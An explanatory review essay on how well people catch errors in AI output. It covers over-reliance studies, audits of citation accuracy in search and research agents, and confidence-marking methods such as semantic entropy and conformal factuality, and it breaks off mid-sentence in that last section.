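An average can hide missed errors. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looking for defects in video games generally did better with AI help. But when the AI misjudged the defect, people using it were right only 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for people working by hand. When the AI described the scene correctly and only its verdict was wrong, however, people using it were right 51.7% of the time, compared with 37.0% by hand.

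The 80% detection rate in the analyst's example may be too high. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. With an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 44%, the analyst's check would save 8.8 minutes, which is still more than the check takes. With a detection rate of 30%, it would save 6 minutes, which is less than the check takes.

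Measures of time saved are misleading if they leave out the time spent checking. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the GDPval paper reports a much smaller speedup for GPT-5, a 2025 model, once an expert has reviewed the output and redone what fails: between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Lijo recommends that researchers report time saved together with the extra errors that get through. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but adds three errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error wastes less than 600 minutes.

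How much people trust or prefer an AI is a poor measure of how well they detect its errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. They recognised its errors better when it showed them similar meals, but they preferred and trusted it more when it listed the ingredients it had identified.

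Fok and Weld object to counting every acceptance of a wrong output as over-reliance, because the same decision would then count as good or bad depending on luck. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time, deferring to the system is sensible even in the rare case where it is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge people by whether they relied on the one more likely to be right, themselves or the system. This is fairer to the user and fits the decision rule better. But measuring how many errors get through still requires counting the wrong outputs that people accept.

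### Testing people when the AI is wrong

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test that looks separately at cases where the AI's advice is wrong. People first answer by themselves, then see the advice, and then give a final answer. The test compares their accuracy before and after they see the wrong advice, which separates the harm done by the advice from the difficulty of the task.

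Liu applied this to data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In one, wrong AI advice cut people's accuracy in judging works of art from 51.2% to 34.0%. Among people with an average of more than 15 years' experience in dermatology, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. In a trip-planning study, average accuracy fell only from 47.3% to 45.7% under wrong advice. Final accuracy ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across versions of the task, but most of that variation was there before anyone saw the advice.

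A second form of the test follows people over time as the AI gets worse. In a chess study, the AI's advice dropped without warning from 80% correct to 20% correct after the twentieth move. The share of good final choices fell from 69.6% to 20.8% over the next five moves, then rose to 32.8% over the last five. The choices people made before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the bad advice probably caused the decline.

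Liu also reports how people did when the AI was right, because a person could do well on misleading cases by ignoring it. In the art study, people who were better at resisting wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. A test that rewarded only resistance to wrong advice would therefore favour tools that discourage people from using the AI at all.

The evidence is limited because each participant in the art and dermatology studies saw only five misleading cases, and all five studies used questions whose answers researchers could mark right or wrong. The method also requires a first answer from the user, which the doctor can't give about a record she hasn't read.

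### Rare errors are easier to miss

The decision rule assumes a fixed detection rate, but people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, so that about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The sessions also differed in that the radiologists knew the second was an experiment, but Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people should try harder with real patients.

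Asking more people doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further, because a majority vote corrects individual mistakes only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

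The main cause appears to be that people require more evidence when they expect few targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people become less willing to report a target, even though they can distinguish targets from other items as well as before. Several of the experiments they review found the effect only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Users of language models often get no such feedback, which might protect them. But Epping's students showed the effect without feedback during the main experiment. The researchers had told them how rare the cancerous cells were, and a user who has heard that a model is 99% accurate may be in a similar position.

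Most of this research is about images, and reading a report is a different task, but research on people who supervise automated systems has had similar results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more failures when a system failed often, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. They can therefore reject too much good advice and still miss the rare failure.

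In the experiments with AI advice, the AI was wrong in about a fifth of the maze and art cases and a quarter of the meal cases. If people grow less alert as errors become rarer, these experiments probably overstate the share of errors the same people would catch from a model that is wrong one time in a hundred.

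## Do citations and links to source passages help people check?

Many AI products now attach sources to their claims so that people can check the claims more easily. If the doctor's summary says the patient has had diabetes since 2009 and links to the note of the diagnosis, she can open that note instead of searching the whole record. A more precise link saves her even more effort. But the link only helps if she opens the note and the note supports the claim.

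### From a whole page to a single cell

Suppose a market report takes from a company's annual report the figure that sales rose 12% in 2025. If the paragraph ends with a link to the whole annual report, an analyst checking the figure may have to search 200 pages, and she may not know which sentences the link covers. With a citation after every sentence, she knows which claim to look for but still has to find it. A quoted passage gives her the exact words, and a reference to a single cell in the sales table gives her the number and its label.

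More precise links save time but show less context. Glassman had to open the page to learn which women the twin rates covered, so a quoted passage should come with a link to its full source.

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with a citation after each claim. It generates the citations in the same way as the rest of the text, so a citation is not a record of where the claim came from. The model can cite the wrong passage, or merge two passages into a claim that neither supports.

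Other systems add citations after the text is written. They split it into claims, search for a passage that resembles each claim, and attach the best match. This works on any text, even one that a model wrote without looking anything up. But a passage can closely resemble a claim without supporting it. For example, "sales in Europe rose 12%" doesn't show that total sales rose 12%. Saxena and colleagues compared the two methods and found a trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how many citations are correct, as cited in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026).

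*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper on AI systems that write research reports, argues that every key claim should link to specific evidence and that the links should expose contradictions between sources. A log of the pages a system visited is not enough, because it doesn't show which page supports which claim.

### SymGen and the wrong cell

SymGen, a method that Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, creates the link while the model writes. The user supplies data in named fields. Wherever the model wants to use a value from the data, it writes a placeholder with the field's name, and ordinary software then fills in the value. Suppose the data for a basketball game include these fields:

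| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `curry.name` | Stephen Curry |
| `curry.points` | 37 |
| `warriors.three_point_percentage` | 38 |

The model writes `{curry.name} scored {curry.points} points`, and the software turns this into "Stephen Curry scored 37 points". When the reader moves the cursor over the 37, the interface shows the field's name and highlights its cell in the table. Because the software copies the value from the table, the model can't introduce an error by recalling it incorrectly.

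The model can still choose the wrong field. If it writes `{warriors.three_point_percentage}` in place of `{curry.points}`, the reader sees "Stephen Curry scored 38 points", with a link to a cell that contains 38. A reader who checks only the number will accept the false sentence, though the label shows that 38 is the team's three-point percentage. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used this error as a practice example in their user study. *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, an article from the researchers' department, MIT EECS, acknowledges that a person checking the text may not notice a wrong field.

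SymGen also doesn't prevent errors in the words around the placeholders. A model could write that Curry scored "only" 37 points when nobody else scored more than 20. The model can also put calculations in placeholders, such as adding the scores from the first two quarters to get the half-time score. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show a case where it added one to the values for no good reason. An invented field name does less harm, because the software prints "undefined" and the reader can see that something went wrong.

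Three of the researchers checked the placeholders in 20 basketball summaries. With both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than 99.5% pointed to the right field, although the data for a game had over 600 fields on average. The researchers also tried adding links afterwards, with a simple program that searched the finished text for each value in the data. Only 35% to 46% of these links were right, since a number like 7 can appear in many fields. A language model would probably do this matching better, but it would still have to guess which field a number came from when several contain the same one.

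For the user study, the researchers recruited 60 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person compared four game summaries with a table of statistics and decided whether each summary was consistent with it. Two of the summaries had SymGen's links and two did not. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing one planted error, which the researchers made by switching a placeholder to another field with a value no more than two away from the correct one. Participants were paid extra for correct answers.

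With the links, people took an average of 1.98 minutes per summary instead of 2.50, about 20% less, and were equally likely to find the errors. This is a little surprising, because every planted error was a wrong field, which the label would have exposed. Perhaps the reward led people to look up most of the numbers in both conditions, so the links only saved them time searching. The study could also have missed a moderate difference, since people saw only about 60 summaries with errors in each condition.

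SymGen made checking faster for people who were already paid to check, but the study doesn't show whether links would get people to check when they otherwise wouldn't. SymGen also needs structured data, such as a table. It could fill in the patient's laboratory results for the doctor, but it couldn't link a sentence about a drug reaction to a typed note from eleven years ago.

### Citation precision and recall

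Researchers who audit citations usually ask how many of the claims have adequate support and how many of the citations provide it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, call these citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of sentences about the world that their citations fully support. Precision is

$$\frac{F + P}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of citations and *F* is the number that fully support their sentence. *P* counts citations that support part of a sentence, but only if the sentence's citations support all of it together and none does so alone.

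Suppose a search assistant answers a question about a museum in four sentences:

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1921. | A | A gives the year |
| It has 40 rooms and a sculpture garden. | B and C | B gives the number of rooms, C describes the garden |
| Entry is free on Sundays. | D | D lists events and doesn't mention prices |
| The east wing reopened last year. | None | |

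The citations fully support the first two of the four sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Of the four citations, A fully supports its sentence, B and C count because together they fully support theirs, and D gives no support. Precision is therefore (1 + 2)/4, or 75%.

A system can improve one measure without helping the reader. If the assistant dropped the citation to page D, precision would rise to 100%, but the claim about Sundays would still have no support. If it cited every page on the internet after every sentence, recall would be high and precision very low. Neither measure shows whether the answer is true, because sources can be wrong and a sentence can be true without a citation. An answer can also score 100% on both and still leave out important information, such as the museum being closed for the summer.

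Liu and colleagues used these measures to audit four search engines that write answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They sent 1,450 queries to each engine in February and March 2023 and asked 34 people to judge the responses. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%, close to the figures in the museum example. Precision was lower where people rated the responses as more helpful, with a correlation of −0.96. The researchers suggest that some engines copied closely from the pages they cited. This made their citations accurate, but the copied sentences often had little to do with the question.

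### Newer audits

These engines are now several generations old, and newer assistants search far more widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the web addresses that models cite exist. The study put questions written by experts in 32 fields to three models with web search. The share of cited addresses that did not work was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For questions about health and medicine, the shares were 17.4%, 7.1% and 5.3%, in the same order.

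A web address can fail because the page has gone offline or because the model invented it. To tell these cases apart, the researchers looked for each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. When ten other models and agents answered a second set of questions, between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited were not in the archive and had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these may have been real pages.

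Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations, had a higher rate of apparently invented web addresses (10.7%) than ordinary search assistants (4.8%). But the study included only two such agents, Google's at 13.3% and OpenAI's at 3.5%.

Software can find most dead links before anyone reads the answer. When Rao and colleagues gave the three search models a tool for testing addresses and let them correct their own citations, the share of links the tool confirmed as broken fell below 1% for all three. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, often because the sites block automated visits or require payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged.

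The medical figures measure whether a link opens, so a doctor can't infer from them how often the page supports the advice. Anyone who clicks a dead link can see that something is wrong, but the error is harder to catch when the link opens a real page about the right disease that doesn't contain the claim.

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm PwC, looked for this problem. They built a research agent, ran it with 14 different models on 130 research questions, and extracted every cited claim from the reports. Software then tested whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the claim. Results for five of the models show the pattern:

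| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

By these figures, a reader learns very little from a quick look at the source. A cited claim from GPT-5.4 had a 47.7% chance of being supported by its source. If the reader checks only that the page is on the right topic, that chance rises to about 51% (47.7 divided by 93.7). To learn more, she has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

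The support figures are probably somewhat too low. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain, so many of the failed claims may be true. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers also tested it against the uncited sentences before it, which counts against a model that cites once per paragraph. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, a small number for a large study. Because of these differences, the two audits don't show whether citations have improved or worsened since 2023.

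More searching also seemed to make the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 take only two search steps, its sources supported 78.6% of its claims. The share fell to 45.9% with up to ten steps and 16.7% with up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% with two steps to 57.9% with 150. Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. Longer searches may instead lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study tested only two models, but a long list of sources doesn't mean that they support the claims.

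Suppose an analyst receives a report with 40 cited claims. At the support rates in the table, about 9 of them would lack support with the best model and about 24 with the worst. If she needs three minutes to open each page and find the passage, checking all 40 takes two hours. If each link opened at the right passage and she needed 20 seconds per claim, it would take about 13 minutes.

### Setting claims beside their evidence

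*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a research tool meant to make this comparison easier for scientists who question a chatbot about a set of papers. A language model extracts the individual claims from each paper in advance. When the chatbot answers a question, the model splits the answer into claims too and matches them with those from the papers. The scientist can click on a claim to see the matching claim and its evidence, and can also see relevant claims that the answer left out. The tool makes mistakes, recovering 62% and 88% of the reference claims in tests on two existing datasets.

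The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, most of whom had at least six years of experience. The participants edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars missions. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a standard interface for the other, in which they could click on a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the source text.

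| Measure | Standard citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Only the drops in trust and usability were statistically significant. People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its text. More than half complained about the time limit of roughly 20 minutes per task, and the tool took about 90 seconds to process a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

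Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour. The gap fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, because PaperTrail gave participants reasons for doubt without giving them time to act on it. But the study is weak evidence that such tools don't help people catch errors. It measured how much of the draft people changed, not how many errors they found, so someone who checked a correct sentence and kept it got the same score as someone who never checked. PaperTrail also attached its evidence to the chatbot's answers rather than to the draft, so participants had to ask about a claim in the draft before they could see its sources.

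### Showing the evidence first

Another way to encourage checking is to show people the evidence before the answer. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried this in *VArify* with a system that answers questions from FoodAtlas, a database of facts that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. Each fact connects two things, such as a food and a chemical it contains.

The researchers first watched five students use an ordinary chat window beside tables of the facts behind each answer. They had set the system to make mistakes and warned the students that it might. The students tended to read the answer first and then look in the tables for something that confirmed it. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information", and another skipped the check when the answer was as expected.

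VArify first shows a short summary of the evidence, and the answer appears only after the user ticks a box confirming that she has reviewed it. She can then inspect the evidence in stages, from groups of foods and chemicals to single facts, and from a fact to its source sentence in the paper. If the system searched for the wrong thing, she can correct the search and ask for a new answer.

Six food scientists tried VArify for about an hour each. One of them doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric, and traced it to the original paper. The researchers in that paper had injected curcumin into the blueberries as an experimental treatment. The mistake arose when software turned the paper into a database entry. Because the answer matched the database, the scientist could find the mistake only by reading the original sentence.

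The same participant noticed that a question about heart disease returned few results. The system had searched for the narrower term "pulmonary heart disease", and correcting it produced more evidence. In both cases, the scientist started looking because something conflicted with what they already knew. Lee and colleagues point out that if the system fails to retrieve a fact the user doesn't know, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

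One participant found the evidence-first order confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the tick box. A language model writes the summary of the evidence, so people may rely on that summary as they would otherwise have relied on the answer. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors people caught. Lee and colleagues don't claim that VArify improves checking.

### Trust in citations that nobody opens

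Citations could do harm if many people trust an answer more because it has sources but never open the links.

PaperTrail's click counts are weak evidence of how often people open sources in everyday use. Participants clicked on source features about 8 times per task with standard citations, but they were in a study about scholarly work and knew that they had to edit the text. The researchers also excluded people who finished each task in under ten minutes without using the tools, who may be the most similar to hurried users. A click also doesn't show that anyone read the source. Participants in PaperTrail could have clicked to expand a panel or to work out how the interface worked.

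Some evidence suggests that links can raise people's confidence more than they improve checking. In the SymGen study, people rated their confidence at 4.63 out of 5 with the links and 4.44 without, although they were no better at finding errors. The difference is small, and these people did use the links, so the study doesn't show what happens when nobody opens them. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which even experts on databases like FoodAtlas could trust wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

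Other evidence suggests that sources can help. Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that in an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), sources reduced over-reliance on the model when it was wrong and supported reliance on it when it was right. PaperTrail's users also became more cautious when they saw more detailed evidence. But both of PaperTrail's interfaces had sources, so the comparison can't show whether people would have trusted the model less without citations.

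To test directly whether citations cause over-reliance, researchers could show people the same wrong answers with links that appear to support them, with irrelevant links, or with no links, and record who opens the links. If people who never opened a link accepted more wrong answers than people who had no links, the citations themselves would be causing over-reliance. In that case, making sure links work and are on topic could make the problem worse, because a reader who glanced at a source would see nothing suspicious.

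## Do confidence marks lead people to the errors?

The analyst with 40 cited claims needed two hours to check them all, partly because she couldn't tell which ones to doubt. A confidence mark is a number, colour or phrase that shows how likely an output, or part of it, is to be right. With good marks, she could check the doubtful claims first and perhaps skip the rest.

Suppose a language model's answer contains 40 claims, four of them wrong, and a tool flags 12 claims, including three of the wrong ones. If a user spends three minutes checking each flagged claim, she finds three errors in 36 minutes, or one every 12 minutes. Checking all 40 claims would take 30 minutes per error, and checking 12 claims at random would find 1.2 errors on average. The fourth error is among the 28 unflagged claims. Checking those would take another 84 minutes, which is worthwhile only if avoiding that error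 matters more to her than the time.

The same tool is much less useful when errors are rare. It flags 75% of wrong claims and 25% of right ones. If one claim in 100 were wrong, it would flag 33 right claims for every wrong one it flagged. A user who keeps checking flagged claims and finding them right may well stop looking at the flags.

Marks can also be accurate on average and still not help her. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If the tool gave every claim in the report a confidence of 90%, its calibration would be perfect, since 36 of the 40 are right, but she would not know which four to check. To direct her to the errors, the tool has to give wrong claims lower marks than right ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen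 wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The flags in the example have an AUROC of 0.75, counting ties as half.

### Token probabilities and the model's own estimate

The cheapest estimate uses the probabilities that a model computes for each token as it writes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turn these into a score for each word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

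$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

A word made of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets an uncertainty of 0.4, and the interface colours it a darker red than a word with an uncertainty of 0.1.

A word can have a low probability just because other words would do as well. After "sales", a model may give "rose", "grew" and "increased" about the same probability, and the tool will then mark whichever one the model picks, although all three are right. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as confusing doubt about meaning with doubt about phrasing. The tool also misses any error to which the model gives a high probability. If the model writes the wrong year with a probability of 0.98, the tool won't mark it.

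Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. People can do this with any chatbot, but the model generates the figure the same way as the rest of its text. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that models often state high confidence in wrong answers. A more careful version, called P(True), shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether one of them is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as the score. With either method, a model that has learned a common misconception will probably endorse it.

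### Agreement among repeated answers

A model with no firm basis for an answer will often give a different one if someone asks again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a question about which protein the drug sotorasib targets. A model sometimes named the right variant of the protein and sometimes a wrong one, although the question stayed the same. Their measure, semantic entropy, is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. It takes three steps:

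1. Ask the model the same question several times, with a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "It opened in 1921" and "The opening year was 1921" do.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread among them.

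In the simplest version, the probability of a group is its share of the answers, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a museum opened. Seven answers give 1921, two give 1923 and one gives 1931. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.35. The calculation groups answers by meaning because a tool that compared exact wordings would report the maximum entropy if the model phrased the same year in ten different ways.

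Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy computed without grouping by meaning. The analyst's imaginary tool, at 0.75, is close to these results. The models tested are now old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller for current models.

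Long texts need extra work, because a model asked to rewrite a sentence of a biography may write about the person's family one time and their career the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. With two questions per claim, a 40-claim report would need 240 extra answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a simpler version, which compares a claim with 25 other outputs for the same prompt and records whether each one supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy of the split among these three groups. A claim that all 25 outputs contradicted would therefore score zero, just like a claim they all supported, so a tool that uses this score should also consider which group is largest.

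Semantic entropy can raise false alarms when right answers differ in detail. A model correctly answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998. When asked again, it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software put these in separate groups and flagged the answer.

Its more serious weakness is that it misses errors that the model repeats. If the model gives the same wrong year ten times, the entropy is zero and the mark shows full confidence. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with mistakes learned from wrong training data or with systematic failures of reasoning. A model might also misread an ambiguous column heading the same way each time. Showing the analyst all ten answers instead of a score wouldn't help, because they would all give the same wrong year. If she checks the most doubtful claims first, she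 will reach these errors last, and some of them, such as popular misconceptions, will seem right to her.

### Reading the model's activations

Some detectors use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a paper on detecting errors in systems that answer from retrieved documents, explains that a probe can estimate semantic entropy from one pass through the model. This takes much less computation because the model doesn't have to generate extra answers. But a probe trained to predict semantic entropy will also learn to give a low score to an error that the model always repeats.

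Developers can instead train a probe on the model's activations, using answers that people have labelled right or wrong. This could catch errors that the model repeats, because people would have labelled those answers wrong. Farquhar and colleagues tried a simple probe and got an average AUROC of 0.687. It did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset, so it needs labelled examples similar to the user's questions. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a person using a commercial chatbot would depend on the provider to build the probe.

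### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 30 programmers were given three short coding tasks, each with a faulty solution written by OpenAI's Codex model. The researchers highlighted the lowest-probability tokens for one task and nothing for another. For the remaining task, they highlighted the tokens that programmers were most likely to change, based on what six earlier participants had changed in the same code.

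Low-probability highlights and highlights based on earlier edits often marked different places. In one example, the low-probability highlight fell on a function's name, which could have been almost anything, while the error was a 1 that should have been −1. With low-probability highlights, programmers took an average of 9.6 minutes and their code passed 30% of the tests. With no highlights, they took 9.3 minutes and their code passed 38%, and with edit-based highlights, they took 8.6 minutes and their code passed 50%. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The only clearly significant difference was that programmers took less time with edit-based highlights than with low-probability ones. The ten-minute limit per task probably hid some of the benefit of edit-based highlights, since 44% of people ran out of time with them, compared with 70% in each of the other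 two conditions.

The edit-based highlights came from corrections people had already made to the same code, and a real tool would rarely have such corrections. The highlights still missed some errors. In one task, changing only the highlighted tokens produced code that passed the visible tests but failed on an unusual input.

Marks can also prompt people to look for more information. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people choosing between cars ran more searches when the interface showed that the model had low confidence in some measurements.

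Villavicencio and colleagues tested where in an answer confidence marks should go. They analysed results from 192 people without medical jobs. Each person got eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no marks. The second saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure. The last group saw words coloured by token probability. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web.

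| | No marks | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Gave the right final answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Coloured words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. By these estimates, agreement rose about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, so people rejected fewer good answers but also caught fewer errors. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy stayed about the same. With a model that is usually right, the same shift would improve accuracy, but people would still miss more errors. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on single words reassure people, perhaps because most words have little or no colour.

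People who saw the diagram of steps did less outside checking. They made an estimated 0.32 link clicks and 0.25 web searches per question, compared with 0.56 and 0.34 for people who saw no marks. The researchers think these people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. They may instead have skipped some unnecessary checks, since their accuracy was about the same. But they took about as long as the others, so they don't seem to have saved any time.

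The marks may have directed people's checking to the errors. People who saw marks on steps searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, and people who saw a mark on the whole answer also reported more searching when it was wrong. People without marks showed no significant difference. The extra searching did not reliably lead people to the right answer, probably because the questions were hard for those without medical training. One participant who reported checking carefully and being highly confident got half the questions right.

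The study can't show that the position of the marks caused these differences, because each group's marks also came from a different method and had a different design. The researchers used marks that might be overconfident, to match what current systems can produce. More accurate marks, or users who knew the subject, might give better results.

### Five checks to spend

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how people choose what to check when they can't check everything. Its 18 participants received long answers from a small model, Qwen3-8B, about a person, a historical event or a scientific topic. They had to prepare each answer for a teammate and could make only five checks, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

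For one answer, participants saw a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. For the other, they used U-Lens, which lists the most doubtful words, sentences and connections between statements in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. Most of the scores in both conditions came from the same classifier, which Mei and colleagues had trained on 7,059 labelled pieces of text. The classifier used signals recorded while the language model wrote to estimate how likely a piece was to have support.

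| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Judgements that were right after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, from 0 to 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in judgement accuracy. With U-Lens, nearly every item people checked was a real error, but they misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked. If they judged correct and incorrect items equally well, they would have identified about 3.5 errors with U-Lens and 2 with sentence labels. This rough estimate suggests that U-Lens helped mainly by leading people to more errors.

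Several participants worried about text that U-Lens did not mark. One said that if the error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence." Another said that when he had time, he also checked the unmarked parts for anything U-Lens had missed, which gave him more work. The fourth error in the analyst's report would be in an unmarked sentence.

The study had no condition without marks. U-Lens also differed from the sentence labels in several ways, so it's unclear whether the ranking, the explanations or the smaller targets helped most. The answers also contained many errors. With a stronger model, someone who checks five claims might easily find that all of them are right.

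### Doubt in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but...". Impersonal expressions of uncertainty were less effective. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which general disclaimers about the limits of language models reduced excessive trust. But a disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it may also make people doubt the right ones.

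A hedge helps a user find errors only if it appears more often with wrong claims than with right ones. The model writes the hedge as part of its text, and Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that its wording can be more or less certain than the facts justify. For example, a model can describe today's weather confidently without access to a forecast. Developers could instead choose the hedge based on a separate score, such as semantic entropy, but the hedge would then miss the same errors as the score. The hedge also has to be next to the claim it applies to, because an analyst who reads "I'm not sure, but..." at the start of a 40-claim report still has to check all 40 claims.

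### Deleting the doubtful claims

A tool can remove doubtful claims instead of marking them. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes a method called conformal factuality for deciding how many to remove. Software splits an output into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold. It sets the threshold using calibration data, which are earlier outputs whose claims someone has checked.

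For each calibration output, the software finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all the errors. Suppose an output has four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the third is wrong. It needs a threshold of 0.6, which also removes the right claim that scored 0.3. With *n* calibration outputs and an accepted failure rate of α, the software sorts the thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

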